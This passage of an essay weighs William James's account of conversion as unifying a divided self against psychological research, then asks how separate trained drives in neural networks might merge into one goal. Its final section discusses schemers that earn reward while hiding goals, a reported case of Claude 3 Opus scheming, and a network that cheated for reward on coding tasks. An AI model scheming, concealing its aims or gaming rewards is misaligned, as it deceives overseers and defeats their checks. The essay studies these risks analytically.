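The study can't show that a spiritual centre reduces conflict, because a person whose goals already fit together may have more room for prayer. Age might also produce the link. Emmons found the fewest spiritual strivings among college men and the most among elderly churchgoing women, who presumably face fewer demands from study and work. A total score could also improve while all the old conflicts remained, as in the invented grid for Bunyan.

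The content of the spiritual goals matters too. Emmons describes two people who score identically on worship attendance, prayer and the importance of religion. One wants to get closer to God and discern his will, while the other wants to avoid disappointing God, feeling guilty and being punished for his sins. Emmons expects the second man's goals to frustrate his spiritual life, and cites a 2003 study in which Ryan and Fiorito found that avoidance-based spiritual goals were associated with less integrated identities. Starbuck had said that most converts struggle away from sin more than they strive towards righteousness. If that struggle continues after conversion, a convert's life may be firmly centred on religion and still be divided.

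### A need for comfort

Even if converts were more divided than other people, the division might not have caused their conversion. James himself did not think division was enough, since he describes in *Lecture IX* people who admire and envy the faith of others but remain spiritually barren. Something else, perhaps a need for comfort, might produce both the unhappiness and the change.

In 1982 the psychologist Chana Ullman published a comparison of forty converts with thirty people who had not converted. The groups differed more in emotional trouble than in intellectual searching, and the converts remembered unhappier childhoods. According to Zinnbauer and Pargament's summary of her later book, *The Transformed Self* (1989), 80 per cent of converts reported serious distress during the two years before they converted. They had felt despair, doubted their own worth, feared rejection and felt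 estranged from others. They also tended to have had difficult relationships with their fathers. Ullman thought a convert might find an all-powerful father in a leader, loving acceptance in a group, or unconditional love in God.

Attachment theory offers an explanation for this. Frightened children seek out the person who looks after them, but a child whose mother is usually cold may learn to stop trying. As an adult, he may turn to God for the security he missed. Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver (1990) found that people who remembered an insecure, distant relationship with their mother were more likely to report a sudden conversion in adolescence or adulthood. Pehr Granqvist and Kirkpatrick pooled the available studies in 2004 and again found that sudden converts remembered less secure childhoods than other people. Securely attached children are thought more likely to adopt their parents'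 religion, or lack of it, so sudden and gradual religious change may have different origins.

On this account, converts are troubled because they feel unloved, and their aims need not conflict. Several of the people Miller and C'de Baca interviewed seem to fit this account. For three days, one woman felt as if she stood outside her body and could not start a sentence. She found it soothing, "like when a mother holds a baby", and the anger that had been eating away at her was gone. Another woman heard a voice promise to be with her always. She stopped drinking that day and never wanted to drink again.

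James had similar evidence. He mentions in a note that a restaurant waiter served as a provisional "Saviour" for John B. Gough, a reformed drunkard whose conversion did not involve God or Jesus. In the same note, he reports the opinion of General Booth, founder of the Salvation Army, that the first step in saving outcasts is to make them feel that some decent human being cares whether they rise or sink.

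One result from Zinnbauer and Pargament also fits. The converts' self-esteem improved from 15.30 to 9.68 (lower scores are better on this scale too), while their self-reliance hardly changed, going from 13.38 to 13.55. One would expect this pattern in people who feel better because they have found someone to rely on. But the self-reliance scale was the least reliable one in the study, and churches also teach people to rely on God.

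Most of this evidence again relies on converts' memories. A convert who exaggerates how bad his old life was may also exaggerate his parents' faults, although one who has learned to forgive them may remember them too kindly. Not every study finds converts unusually troubled. F. J. Roberts, in a 1965 study that Zinnbauer and Pargament cite, found no correlation between neuroticism and conversion.

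James's criticism of Leuba predates attachment theory but is relevant to it. Leuba had traced religion to a feeling of sin and "un-wholeness", which makes people crave relief as bodily pain does. James thought this covered an immense number of cases but left out people like Tolstoy, who was tormented by the apparent meaninglessness of life. Comfort is similarly incomplete as an explanation, since some converts want an answer more than they want affection. Tolstoy is an awkward example for this objection, however, because he had lost both parents before he was nine.

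James's secular cases illustrate this better. Jouffroy gave up a faith that comforted him, and trading cattle gave Foster's miser no substitute for a loving father. A need for comfort may explain why some people turn to God, and perhaps why they do so suddenly, but it doesn't explain how a new aim can come to dominate someone's life when it offers no comfort.

### Growing up

If Starbuck was right that the typical conversion only hastens a normal part of adolescence, then a divided self does not cause conversion. Growing up would both cause the division and end it. Young people in evangelical churches would learn to call the end of it conversion, while those in some other churches would go through the same change without calling it that.

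Growing up could explain much of the change that Zinnbauer and Pargament's converts reported, because the study's design gave them longer to mature. They had converted within the previous two years and described themselves as they were six months before converting, so they were looking back between six and thirty months. The unchanged students looked back only six months, and their average self-identity score improved by 0.48 points in that time. If the conversions were spread evenly over the two years, the average convert was looking back eighteen months, three times as far. At the same rate of progress, he would have improved by 1.44 points without converting, nearly half of the 3.13 points that the converts reported. For someone looking back thirty months, the figure would be 2.4 points. The estimate is crude, since people don't mature at a constant rate and the unchanged students may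 also have misremembered. Asking everyone about the same dates would have avoided the unequal intervals.

James accepted Starbuck's view of ordinary youthful conversions and said he would concentrate on "sporadic adult cases". Augustine was in his early thirties when he converted, and Tolstoy's crisis came when he was about fifty. Stephen Bradley thought he had been fully converted at fourteen, and nine years later had the experience that James describes. The *Red Deer Advocate* column likewise says that quantum changes typically happen later in life.

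These cases show that people can convert long after adolescence, but they cannot show that division explains the far more common conversions of teenagers, for which James had already accepted Starbuck's explanation. By leaving teenagers out, James also gave up most of his statistical evidence, since Starbuck's figures came largely from young people.

### A script from the pulpit

James Bissett Pratt, a philosopher who had studied under William James at Harvard, objected in *The Religious Consciousness* (1920) that James and Starbuck had mistaken the product of one kind of theology for a general law of the mind. Evangelical churches taught that people must despair of themselves before God will save them, so young people in those churches looked for despair in themselves and found it. Pratt estimated that at least nine in ten of the converts in the questionnaire studies would have had nothing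 violent or depressing to report if their churches had not taught them to expect it.

The figure is only Pratt's guess, since nobody could have counted this. He did not think that all the turmoil was borrowed, and Zinnbauer and Pargament cite four of his case studies as further examples of conversion after distress. But his criticism is harder to answer than Beckford's, because a script can shape the experience as well as the memory of it. For example, a girl who has heard every Sunday that she is a wretched sinner may come to feel wretched.

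In one of Zinnbauer and Pargament's interviews, a convert described reading the Book of Revelation, which "really freaked me out". The next day the student went to a minister, who explained that the way to avoid hell was to accept Jesus, and the student accepted Jesus that day. The account describes fear and a ready-made remedy, with no sign of competing aims. In another interview, a student who had grown more religious without converting said that she had felt something missing and was not "as whole as I could be". Her description is close to James's definition, but she wondered aloud whether the feeling came from her Baptist upbringing.

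James had anticipated much of the objection. He says in Lecture IX that ordinary conversions take their form from suggestion and imitation, and that Catholics and Episcopalians, who rely more on the sacraments, do not usually go through the same anxiety and conviction of sin. He also quotes the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who had watched converts revise their stories. Edwards wrote that their experience often looks like "a confused chaos" at first. They pick out the parts that most resemble the steps they have been taught to expect, then think and talk about them until those parts stand out and the rest fade. Ministers who want a clear account encourage the process. Edwards also edited the life of David Brainerd, from which James took his best example of self-surrender.

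James answers that "every imitative phenomenon must once have had its original", and that we are more likely to find originals among adults who convert on their own. This is reasonable, but the original of a doctrine may be a theologian's argument or a single famous convert such as Saint Paul, and neither would show that conversion generally begins with a divided self.

Some of his adults also had other converts around them. During the revival of 1829, young converts kept asking Bradley whether he had religion. He said he hoped so, but this didn't satisfy them, because they *knew* they had it. He asked them to pray for him and began to think it was time he had it too. Hadley had a roomful of rescued drunkards to imitate.

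The people Miller and C'de Baca interviewed offer a better test. Most had told at most two people about their experience, and were astonished to learn that it happened to others. They no doubt knew stories of sudden change, such as Scrooge's, but they had no congregation with whom to rehearse their own. They agreed fairly well that the change was sudden, came from outside their own will, and brought peace. They agreed much less about whether a crisis came first, which is the part evangelical teaching prescribes. We should expect this pattern if Pratt was right, although people who answer a newspaper request are hardly a fair sample of those who have never heard a revival sermon.

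A script cannot account for every case. In another note, James mentions the crisis of the philosopher John Stuart Mill, whose father had brought him up without any religion. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realised that he would not. He sank into a long apathy, which began to lift when he read, in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, how a boy whose father had died resolved to take his place in the family. The father in this story could support the view that converts need comfort, and Mill's age could support Starbuck's view. The case gives less support to a theory of warring aims, because Mill had one great aim, to reform the world, and his trouble was that he had stopped caring about it.

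## Studies that follow people before and after conversion

Prospective studies avoid relying on converts' memories by measuring people before anyone knows who will convert. Researchers question a large group several times over a few years, then look up the earlier answers of those who changed religion.

These studies have to follow a large group, though conversion is more common than one might expect. *Faith after an Earthquake* covers 3,745 New Zealanders who answered surveys in 2009 and 2011. Of the 2,037 who had no religion in 2009, 214 (about one in ten) had one two years later. Of the 1,708 who began with a religion, 248 had given it up. In the three American panel surveys used in *Is becoming born again a transformative experience*, about one respondent in ten adopted or dropped the label "born-again".

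Most of these studies count someone as a convert if his stated religion changes between surveys. This includes people James would have left out, such as a man who joins a church to please his fiancée, and people who tick the wrong box. If 2 per cent of the New Zealanders answered wrongly in each survey, about 147 of them would seem to have changed religion when they hadn't, nearly a third of the 462 who appeared to change. Such errors make any real difference between converts and other people look smaller, so a finding of no difference is weaker evidence than it seems.

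### Distress before conversion

*In search of the psychological antecedents and consequences of Christian conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) tested whether converts were unusual before they converted. The researchers recruited Chinese participants through churches and universities in Hong Kong and Macau and through Facebook advertisements, and surveyed them six times over three years. Of 455 people who were not Christians in the first two surveys, 46 called themselves Christians in the last. These 46 were about 24 years old on average, and all but two had previously had no religion.

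The questionnaires covered five broad personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness), ten values, five general beliefs about the world, and symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. None of these groups of measures distinguished the future converts from the others, and neither did major life events or having religious friends. Hui and colleagues conclude that anyone, "neurotic or poised, sick or healthy", can become a Christian without a predisposition or a triggering event.

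Their data don't show that the converts had been as calm as everyone else before converting. They compared the 46 converts with 92 similar non-believers who did not convert. A comparison of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Even so, the converts had been significantly more anxious at the start, by about 0.38 standard deviations. This could be luck, since testing three symptoms separately carries up to a 14 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

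A single early measurement can also miss a crisis. If Ullman was right that 80 per cent of converts go through serious distress in the two years before they convert, and if each episode lasts six months, only about 20 per cent of future converts would be in distress at any given moment in those two years. The Hong Kong results therefore count against the idea that most converts are chronically unhappy, but they are much weaker evidence against a crisis shortly before conversion.

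People who believed that only one religion is true had about 19 times the odds of converting (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 6.5 to 58). This is a strange belief for someone with no religion, and it suggests that some of them already suspected which religion was true. That would fit James's view that the ideas behind a conversion can be present at the edge of a person's mind beforehand. By the same reasoning, belief in a personal God should also have predicted conversion, but it did not.

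A much larger American study found slightly more distress beforehand. In *Between Vulnerability and Connection*, Chen, Wilkinson and Cowden (2025) used interviews with 10,529 people whose average age was about 15 in 1994–95. By 2001–02, 1,798 of them said that a religious or spiritual experience had changed their lives since the first interview. As teenagers, these people had reported more depressive symptoms than the rest, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and they had been just as happy and had just as much self-esteem. Slightly more of them had been maltreated by their parents (21 per cent, compared with 19 per cent).

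They differed much more in religion. About 44 per cent had already been going to services every week, compared with 32 per cent of the others, and 49 per cent had prayed every day, compared with 34 per cent. So many of these experiences must have deepened an existing faith. That still fits James's definition of conversion, which does not require starting as an unbeliever.

Some prospective evidence also supports the attachment theory of conversion. Hui and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Lee Kirkpatrick found that women with an anxious attachment style were more likely than other women to convert within the next four years. He found no such difference among men.

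*Religious switching and mental disorders in young adulthood* (Reini, Kolk and Saarela, 2025) uses Finnish registers of about 1.06 million people rather than questionnaires. The registers record each person's religious denomination and any sick leave of at least twelve days that a doctor has certified for a mental disorder. Lutherans who left for a smaller religion went on such leave at 2.18 times the rate of Lutherans who had not switched. Among siblings, after adjustment for other differences, the ratio was 1.72. But people who moved from no religion into the Lutheran church had a ratio of 1.53, hardly higher than the 1.44 for people who stayed without a religion. The added risk was found mainly among people who had left a religion, whether or not they joined another.

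Reini and colleagues then compared each person who switched with the same person at other times. Sick leave increased more steeply in the years before the switch than in the years after it, and it did not return to its old level. This is better evidence of trouble beforehand than a convert's own story, because church teaching doesn't shape what doctors record. However, most Finns belong to the state church by tradition, and a register can't show whether someone who left or joined it went through an inner change.

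None of these measures shows whether anyone was divided. Goal conflict and distress are only weakly related, with correlations of around .2 in several of the studies in Iszard's review. If that figure is right, converts who began one standard deviation more conflicted than other people would on average be 0.2 standard deviations more distressed. The Hong Kong study had about a one in five chance of detecting a difference that small. All 46 converts could have begun divided, as James claimed, and these questionnaires would probably not have detected it.

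### Values, traits and moods afterwards

To see what changed, Hui and colleagues compared the converts with two groups of 92 people, one Christian throughout the three years and the other non-Christian throughout. Eight measures changed differently in the three groups. The last column gives the share of the variation in people's changes that is associated with the group they belonged to:

| Measure | What happened to the converts | Share |
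|---|---|---|
| Stress | Fell more than in the other groups | 6.9% |
| Valuing tradition | Rose | 5.7% |
| Belief that religion does good | Rose | 4.6% |
| Valuing achievement | Fell more than in the other groups | 4.0% |
| Anxiety | Fell more than in the other groups | 3.9% |
| Valuing benevolence | Rose, while it fell in the other groups | 3.8% |
| Valuing conformity | Fell | 3.5% |
| Valuing power | Hardly changed, while it rose among non-believers | 3.5% |

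The effects are modest, but chance alone would produce only about one significant result among the 23 measures, so something had changed. The shift from achievement towards benevolence and tradition is roughly what we should expect if religious aims were moving to the centre. But the result for tradition is hard to interpret because the answers each person gave to the questions about it were barely consistent (a reliability of .35, where 1 is perfect). The fall in conformity was surprising because Christians usually value it more than other people do. Hui and colleagues suggest that becoming a Christian in a largely secular society requires resisting social pressure.

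It is less clear that conversion relieved the stress and anxiety. The non-believers resembled the converts in age, sex, education and income, but the converts had been more anxious to begin with. People who convert during an anxious period would probably have calmed down somewhat anyway.

The largest improvements in personality come from studies that rely on memory. In a 2011 study that Hui and colleagues describe, Halama and Lačná asked converts and people close to them to recall what the converts used to be like. Both groups remembered the converts as less emotionally stable, extraverted, agreeable and conscientious before conversion. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) instead used eleven waves of data from about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 converted to Christianity. At the time of conversion, these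 people became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable. The two studies involved different converts, but their results show opposite changes in these three traits. This is roughly what we should expect if, as Beckford argued, converts reconstruct their pasts as worse than they were, and the people close to them may do the same.

Bleidorn and colleagues also found no change in the Dutch converts' well-being, although James expected conversion to bring relief. A simple before-and-after comparison of 181 people should have a good chance of detecting a change of about 0.2 standard deviations.

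The converts prayed more and went to more services as conversion approached, though their belief in God did not increase. Many may have already believed, in a way that made little difference to their lives, and then begun to act on that belief. This would be a good example of what James meant by an idea moving from the edge to the centre. But someone might also start going to church because his wife goes, and a survey of how often people pray does not show why they do it.

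In *Religion and the Development of Character*, Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2020) also looked for personality changes before and after conversion. According to an article on the religion website Patheos, they followed 31,604 people in New Zealand over nine years and found no change before conversion. Afterwards, converts became more conscientious, more honest and modest, and more prone to anxiety and other negative emotions (neuroticism).

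Two large panels therefore suggest that converts become a little less emotionally stable. Patheos proposes that conversion isolates people in a country as secular as New Zealand, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the converts in Hong Kong and Macau also lived among mostly secular people and became less anxious. Timing may matter more, since the Dutch decline came around the time of conversion, whereas some of the Chinese converts had already had a year or two to settle down. Converting can mean quarrelling with one's family and finding new friends, which might well be upsetting at first and comforting later.

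By 2008, the people in the American study who had reported a life-changing experience were lonelier than others and more likely to have a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, but they also volunteered and voted more. Chen and colleagues adjusted for many differences between the participants as teenagers, but they could not rule out that a death or an illness in the intervening years had caused both the experience and the later loneliness and stress disorder.

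Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) proposed in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* that the effect of conversion on personality depends on which level of personality one examines. In their view, conversion barely affects basic traits but can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life means. They acknowledged that most of the research they relied on was retrospective.

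The later studies support the proposal about traits fairly well. Hui and colleagues found no distinctive change in any of the five traits, and the Dutch changes were small. The New Zealand results fit less easily. At the other levels, the Chinese converts' values changed modestly, and the Dutch converts' feelings about their lives did not change. The proposal about goals, which matters most for James, remains largely untested, because none of these researchers asked people before and after conversion what they were trying to do. A value such as benevolence is too general to serve as a goal, and two people who value it equally may be trying to do quite different things.

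### How long the change lasts

Starbuck's church members rarely changed their faith, but he could not survey people who had left. In *Psychological changes during faith exit* (2018), Hui, Cheung and colleagues followed 632 Chinese Protestants, and 188 of them, about 30 per cent, left the faith within three years. That is much higher than Starbuck's six in a hundred, but it is not the rate for converts, because the 632 included people who had grown up as Christians.

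The people who later left already had beliefs and values more like those of non-believers. Hui and colleagues infer that the change may have begun long before they left, as it did for Jouffroy, though some of them may never have had a very Christian outlook. The Dutch data are firmer evidence, because Bleidorn and colleagues tracked the 450 people who gave up Christianity and found that their belief and practice declined both before and after they left. After leaving, about half of the Chinese leavers at first had fewer psychological symptoms and the other half had more, so leaving did not bring everyone the relief that James expected of any unification.

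Schnitker, Felke, Barrett and Emmons (2014), in *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents Attending Young Life Summer Camp*, studied teenagers at camps where they could expect many transformations at once. Young Life is an evangelistic Christian organisation whose camps end with an invitation to commit, or recommit, one's life to Jesus. The researchers gave questionnaires to 137 European teenagers shortly before camp, on the way home, and a year later. Of the 134 who answered on the way home, 42 said they had recommitted their lives to God, and two said they had committed for the first time.

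Only 45 teenagers completed all three questionnaires. Neither of the two new believers was among them, so the "transformations" in the results are ten recommitments. Recommitting was only weakly related to change over the following year, correlating .10 with change in religious commitment and .09 with change in spirituality. When the researchers asked again after a year, 22 per cent of the teenagers were not sure whether they had recommitted at camp.

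Recommitment did predict better "intrapsychic functioning", a combination of life satisfaction, self-esteem, vitality, loneliness and depressive symptoms. None of these measures whether a person's aims conflict, so the result doesn't show whether the self became more unified in James's sense. The teenagers' scores also fell on average over the year. The correlations in the paper imply that they fell by about 0.23 points among those who recommitted and 0.39 among the rest, so recommitment went with a smaller decline rather than an improvement. A sense of purpose in life depended more on taking part in Young Life's activities during the year than on anything the teenagers had decided at camp.

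The study nearly provided the evidence James's theory needs. Emmons was one of the researchers, and the first questionnaire included a short version of his strivings assessment, which could have shown whether the teenagers' goals conflicted. The teenagers found it too taxing, so the researchers dropped it from the later questionnaires.

### A study that would test James

None of these studies measured goal conflict both before and after conversion. A study that did could begin with 4,000 young adults who have no religion. At the New Zealand rate, about 420 of them would convert within two years. If half of these dropped out or had ticked the wrong box, 210 would remain. The study could then compare them with twice as many people who did not convert, and reliably detect a difference in conflict of about 0.24 standard deviations.

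A study that followed people from before conversion to after it would be expensive. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026) drew on two decades of research into faith development, but had longitudinal data for only 502 of its 4,451 participants.

The striving grid would have to be shorter than usual. Eight strivings instead of fifteen would require only 56 judgements, which most adults could probably manage every six months. Researchers should score harm and help separately, and ask whether two goals would still conflict if the person had more time. They should also ask about unwelcome desires, which people tend to leave off their lists.

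At each survey, participants would list their current strivings and also rate the ones they listed at the start. Otherwise, a convert who stopped mentioning an old desire would appear less conflicted even if he still felt it. Rating the old strivings again would also help distinguish desires that had been eliminated from those that had been subordinated or integrated.

For one week in each survey period, a phone could prompt participants several times a day to record what they were doing, which goal it served, and what else they wanted. These records would reveal alternation, which the grid misses, and show whether a convert's religious aims govern what he does or only rank first on his list. Friends could also report on his behaviour, because he might be inclined to see improvement everywhere.

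In a 1981 study that Schnitker and colleagues describe, Paloutzian found that people who had converted within the past week had a very strong sense of purpose. Those who had converted a month earlier were no different from non-converts, and those who had converted six months earlier had a moderately strong sense of purpose. He compared different people at each stage, but a study that measured converts only once could get different results depending on when it measured them. Anyone who reports a conversion should therefore answer extra questions within a week, after a month and after six months, and then at the usual intervals for at least two more years. The researchers should keep following those who leave the faith.

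To test James's claim that converts begin divided, researchers need a comparison group of similar age, sex and education, but they can't also match the groups on conflict, since that would remove the difference they are testing for. To test whether conversion reduces conflict, they need to compare converts with people who were equally conflicted and did not convert, because people with unusually high conflict scores tend to score lower the next time whether or not they convert.

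To help separate James's theory from its rivals, the researchers would also follow people who grow more religious without reporting a conversion, a group that closely resembled the converts in Zinnbauer and Pargament's study. They would include people who take up a demanding secular aim, such as a political cause, because James held that the process is the same for them. They would recruit converts both from churches that preach despair over sin and from churches that don't. At the end, they would ask the converts to recall how conflicted they had been and compare this with what they said at the time.

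The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Conflict before conversion | Conflict afterwards | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| James's theory | Higher than in similar people, or rising | Falls further than in equally conflicted people who don't convert | The same pattern appears with secular aims |
| Growing up | High in young people generally | Falls equally in those who don't convert | Little or no pattern among older converts |
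| A need for comfort | Ordinary | Little change | Loneliness or insecurity is high before and falls afterwards |
| A religious script | Ordinary, or raised only where churches teach despair | Falls only if teaching had raised it | Converts may recall more conflict than they reported |

James's account would be in doubt if converts had been no more conflicted before conversion than similar people, and no more conflicted than they had been a year or two earlier. With 210 converts, an observed difference of zero would rule out a true average difference of more than about 0.17 standard deviations. His account would also be in doubt if conflict fell just as far in equally conflicted people who never converted, or if converts listed religious goals but went on living by their old ones. If conflict fell but returned within two years, the results would support his claim that conversion brings relief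 but not his claim that the change is stable.

A defender of James could still say that most of the 210 were ordinary converts and that he meant the dramatic adult cases. The researchers should decide in advance which conversions count as sudden, and analyse older converts separately from students. If only the sudden converts showed the pattern, the results would support a narrower theory than the one James proposed, limited to sudden conversion.

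Even this study could not assign people to convert at random. Trials of psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, come closest to doing so. Chen and colleagues report that participants in these trials often lose their ordinary sense of self and feel a profound unity, and that such experiences predicted greater altruism and social connection two months later, as rated by both the participants and other people. Researchers could easily add a short striving grid to such a trial. If the participants' goals came to conflict less than those of a control group, that would be evidence that a single overwhelming experience can help to unify a person's aims. However, a person could well feel at one with the universe and, days later, be as torn as ever between work and family.

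## How separate drives in a trained network could become one goal

Consolidation in a network is in principle easier to study than conversion in a person. Researchers can't assign people to convert, but they can choose how to train a network, save copies of it during training and give every copy the same tests. In a convincing experiment, they would find several separate drives in an early copy, then a single goal governing behaviour in the same contexts in a later copy. Most experiments so far have tested only finished networks, so at best they show how unified a network is, not how it became unified.

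### How training produces separate drives

A network can develop separate heuristic drives to pass tests and to win approval during reward training, even though it starts with neither. It sometimes happens to run the tests before finishing a coding task, and those attempts tend to score higher. Training then strengthens the internal computations that made those attempts more likely. Many of these computations respond to particular features of the task, such as a file of tests, so strengthening them mostly changes what the network does when such a file is present. The drive for approval develops in the same way from computations that respond to a user's mood, and nothing in the training procedure connects the two drives.

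Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes a similar process in people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This forms a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar contexts. Several shards can be active at once and compete for control, each making some actions more likely.

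On this view, no central goal has to settle the matter. Suppose a user asks whether a program works, and it doesn't. In a coding session, the drive to pass tests might add 3 to the score for admitting the fault, while the drive for approval adds 2 to the score for offering reassurance. Networks commonly turn such scores into probabilities with a formula in which a lead of *d* gives odds of e^*d* to 1, so this network would admit the fault about 73 per cent of the time. If an anxious user in a casual chat changed the numbers to 1 and 4, it would admit the fault only about 5 per cent of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

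In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) give a more general account. They call any computation that influences a network's actions a cognitive pattern, and they measure its influence by how much the actions would change without it. Some patterns are crude, like a robot's tendency to grab whenever it detects trash in front of it. Others amount to motives, because they favour actions the network predicts will bring about some result. Training strengthens either kind of pattern if the behaviour it causes earns reward. A drive to pass tests therefore gains influence as long as passing tests earns reward, whether or not anyone intended the network to have that drive.

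### Different motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second network that rates its work. An agent driven only to pass the correct tests would do well but not perfectly, because some tests contain errors and passing those also earns reward. Several quite different motives would earn the maximum. A reward-seeker pursues the reward itself. A schemer earns reward as a means to a hidden goal, such as making paperclips in the distant future. An "optimal kludge" has separate drives to pass correct tests, pass faulty ones and please the rater, all with exactly the right weights. The kludge could behave identically to the reward-seeker throughout training, even though it has no single goal.

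Even a schemer may have more than one goal. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, has schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemes. They acknowledge that it may care about both goals in both kinds of context. But if the goal a network schemes for can depend on context, the network could hide its aims without having combined them all into one.

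The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows why the score can't reveal which arrangement a network has. Suppose that the drives for tests and for approval favour the same action in 98 of every 100 episodes, an episode being one complete attempt at a task. In the other two they favour different actions, and the wrong choice costs 1 point. A network that chooses at random will be wrong in half of these conflicts, so its average loss per episode is

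2/100 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.01.

A single goal of getting the highest score would recover this loss, provided the network could work out which action scored higher. A rule could also recover it by following the drive to pass tests when an automatic grader marks the work and the drive to win approval when a person does. Both arrangements earn the same reward, so reward alone does not favour the single goal. The loss is also small, because the drives agree in 98 per cent of the network's training.

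### What could favour a single goal

The balance changes if new kinds of task keep arriving. Suppose the network in the illustration needs 20 conflicts of a given kind to learn which drive to follow. At two conflicts per 100 episodes, this takes 1,000 episodes, and the network loses about 10 points by guessing in the meantime. With fifty kinds of task, it loses about 500 points. A network with one goal that it could already apply to new tasks would avoid most of this loss.

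Mallen and Shlegeris make the same argument without the numbers. A network with piecemeal drives will sometimes meet a task for which it has no suitable drive, although it knows what would score well. Each time, training strengthens any more general motive that would have produced the high-scoring action. They compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising texts, because a pattern that applies widely gets more reinforcement. The argument depends on varied training. If developers use only a handful of ways to calculate reward, as Mallen and Shlegeris think plausible, a separate drive for each would be enough.

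*Physics of RL* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It divides a network's attempts into those in which the network reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on a local heuristic. Whichever kind scores better becomes more common, practice improves both, and progress on one task carries over partly to similar ones. The outcome then depends on whether reasoning about reward becomes common before the local heuristic catches up. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the network reasons about reward in 1 attempt in 1,000 at first, and the log-odds of this rise by 0.1 per unit of training for as long as such attempts score better. Reaching even odds would take about 69 units. But if the local heuristic catches up after 30 units, the growth stops when the network reasons about reward in only about 2 per cent of attempts.

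Now suppose the network trains on 101 tasks at once, and each task passes on 5 per cent of its effect to each of the others. The odds then grow 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 times as fast and become even after 11.5 units, long before the local heuristics catch up (assuming the heuristics don't carry over between tasks). In simulations of the full model, reward-seeking could also take over when the tasks were varied enough, even if it started out very rare.

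No one has yet tested this model on a real network, and the article acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that practice with local heuristics does not improve reward-seeking. A reader of the article raised a more basic difficulty. Arithmetic also carries over well from task to task, but it is not a form of reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore produce general skills that serve many separate drives.

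Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, one could separate a "goal slot" from a "goal-pursuing engine", meaning the knowledge and planning ability that would serve whatever goal was in the slot. A messy system acts from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires", and it is hard to tell which of its aims are ultimate and which are means, or even to tell its aims from its beliefs. Carlsmith expects any AI that can do many different tasks at a human level to have some reusable ability to plan. He's surely right, but such an AI could still have more than one goal. The same planner could serve the drive to pass tests in one conversation and the drive for approval in the next.

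### When a simpler value absorbs the others

In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) proposes that one value could replace several if an agent came to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. In his clearest example, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian. She then values honesty only as a means to people's welfare, and starts lying when lying would do more good. An AI whose values included forming emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might similarly come to treat both as ways of gaining influence over people. Its behaviour need not change at first, because it would still have reason to do both.

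Ngo thinks two pressures determine how far the drives merge: simplicity and conservatism (the tendency to preserve existing values). Neural networks are known to favour simple solutions that apply widely, and developers often add penalties that strengthen this bias. But training changes a network only a little at a time, which favours conservatism. The network might also reason about how to trade off its aims in an unfamiliar situation, and later training could then turn its conclusion into a habit.

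Some of Ngo's readers were not persuaded. One asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W. It might use W as a quick guide to what serves the other three, but it would keep checking W against them. Ngo answered that X and Y sometimes conflict, and that the agent has no procedure for choosing between them until it systematizes them. He added that a capable agent would notice that this part of its thinking made no sense and correct it. His answer shows that the agent needs some procedure, but not that it needs a new value, because fixed weights for X and Y, or a rule for each context, would also resolve the conflict.

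Ngo doubts that AIs will systematize as much as people do. He suggests that human brains have less space and data than artificial networks, so they need simple values more. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. For example, an AI that values acquiring resources may come to value only money if money is the only resource in its further training. The two processes can work together. If all but one of an AI's values merge, the remaining value becomes an inefficient exception, and further training may remove it.

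These arguments mostly treat the network as something that training shapes from outside. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), says that the original model left out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motives. If so, a network's goals could merge because of what it thinks about while people are using it, and its training rewards would predict the result poorly.

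### Why the drives might stay separate

Separate drives have a practical advantage in speed, because a drive that reacts to a test file takes less computation than reasoning from an ultimate goal to the action that serves it. But a network with a single goal could use the same shortcuts if it could tell when to override them. Finding many quick heuristics in a network therefore wouldn't show that it lacked a single goal.

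The history of training also matters. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a network that tries a crude form of cheating early on and is caught and penalised. It may never try a subtler form that would have earned more, so training never rewards that form. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics, because the strategies a network happens to explore first become more and more likely. Mallen and Shlegeris think that today's models still owe much of their behaviour to the text they first learned to predict. A kludge with slightly wrong weights could survive for the same reason, even if a single goal would score better.

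Anthropic researchers trained a network that sought to cheat for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. This is close to what shard theory predicts. The example shows that training can leave a network with two separate dispositions, although it can't show that they would have stayed separate under longer or more varied training.

### Early experiments with mazes and arithmetic

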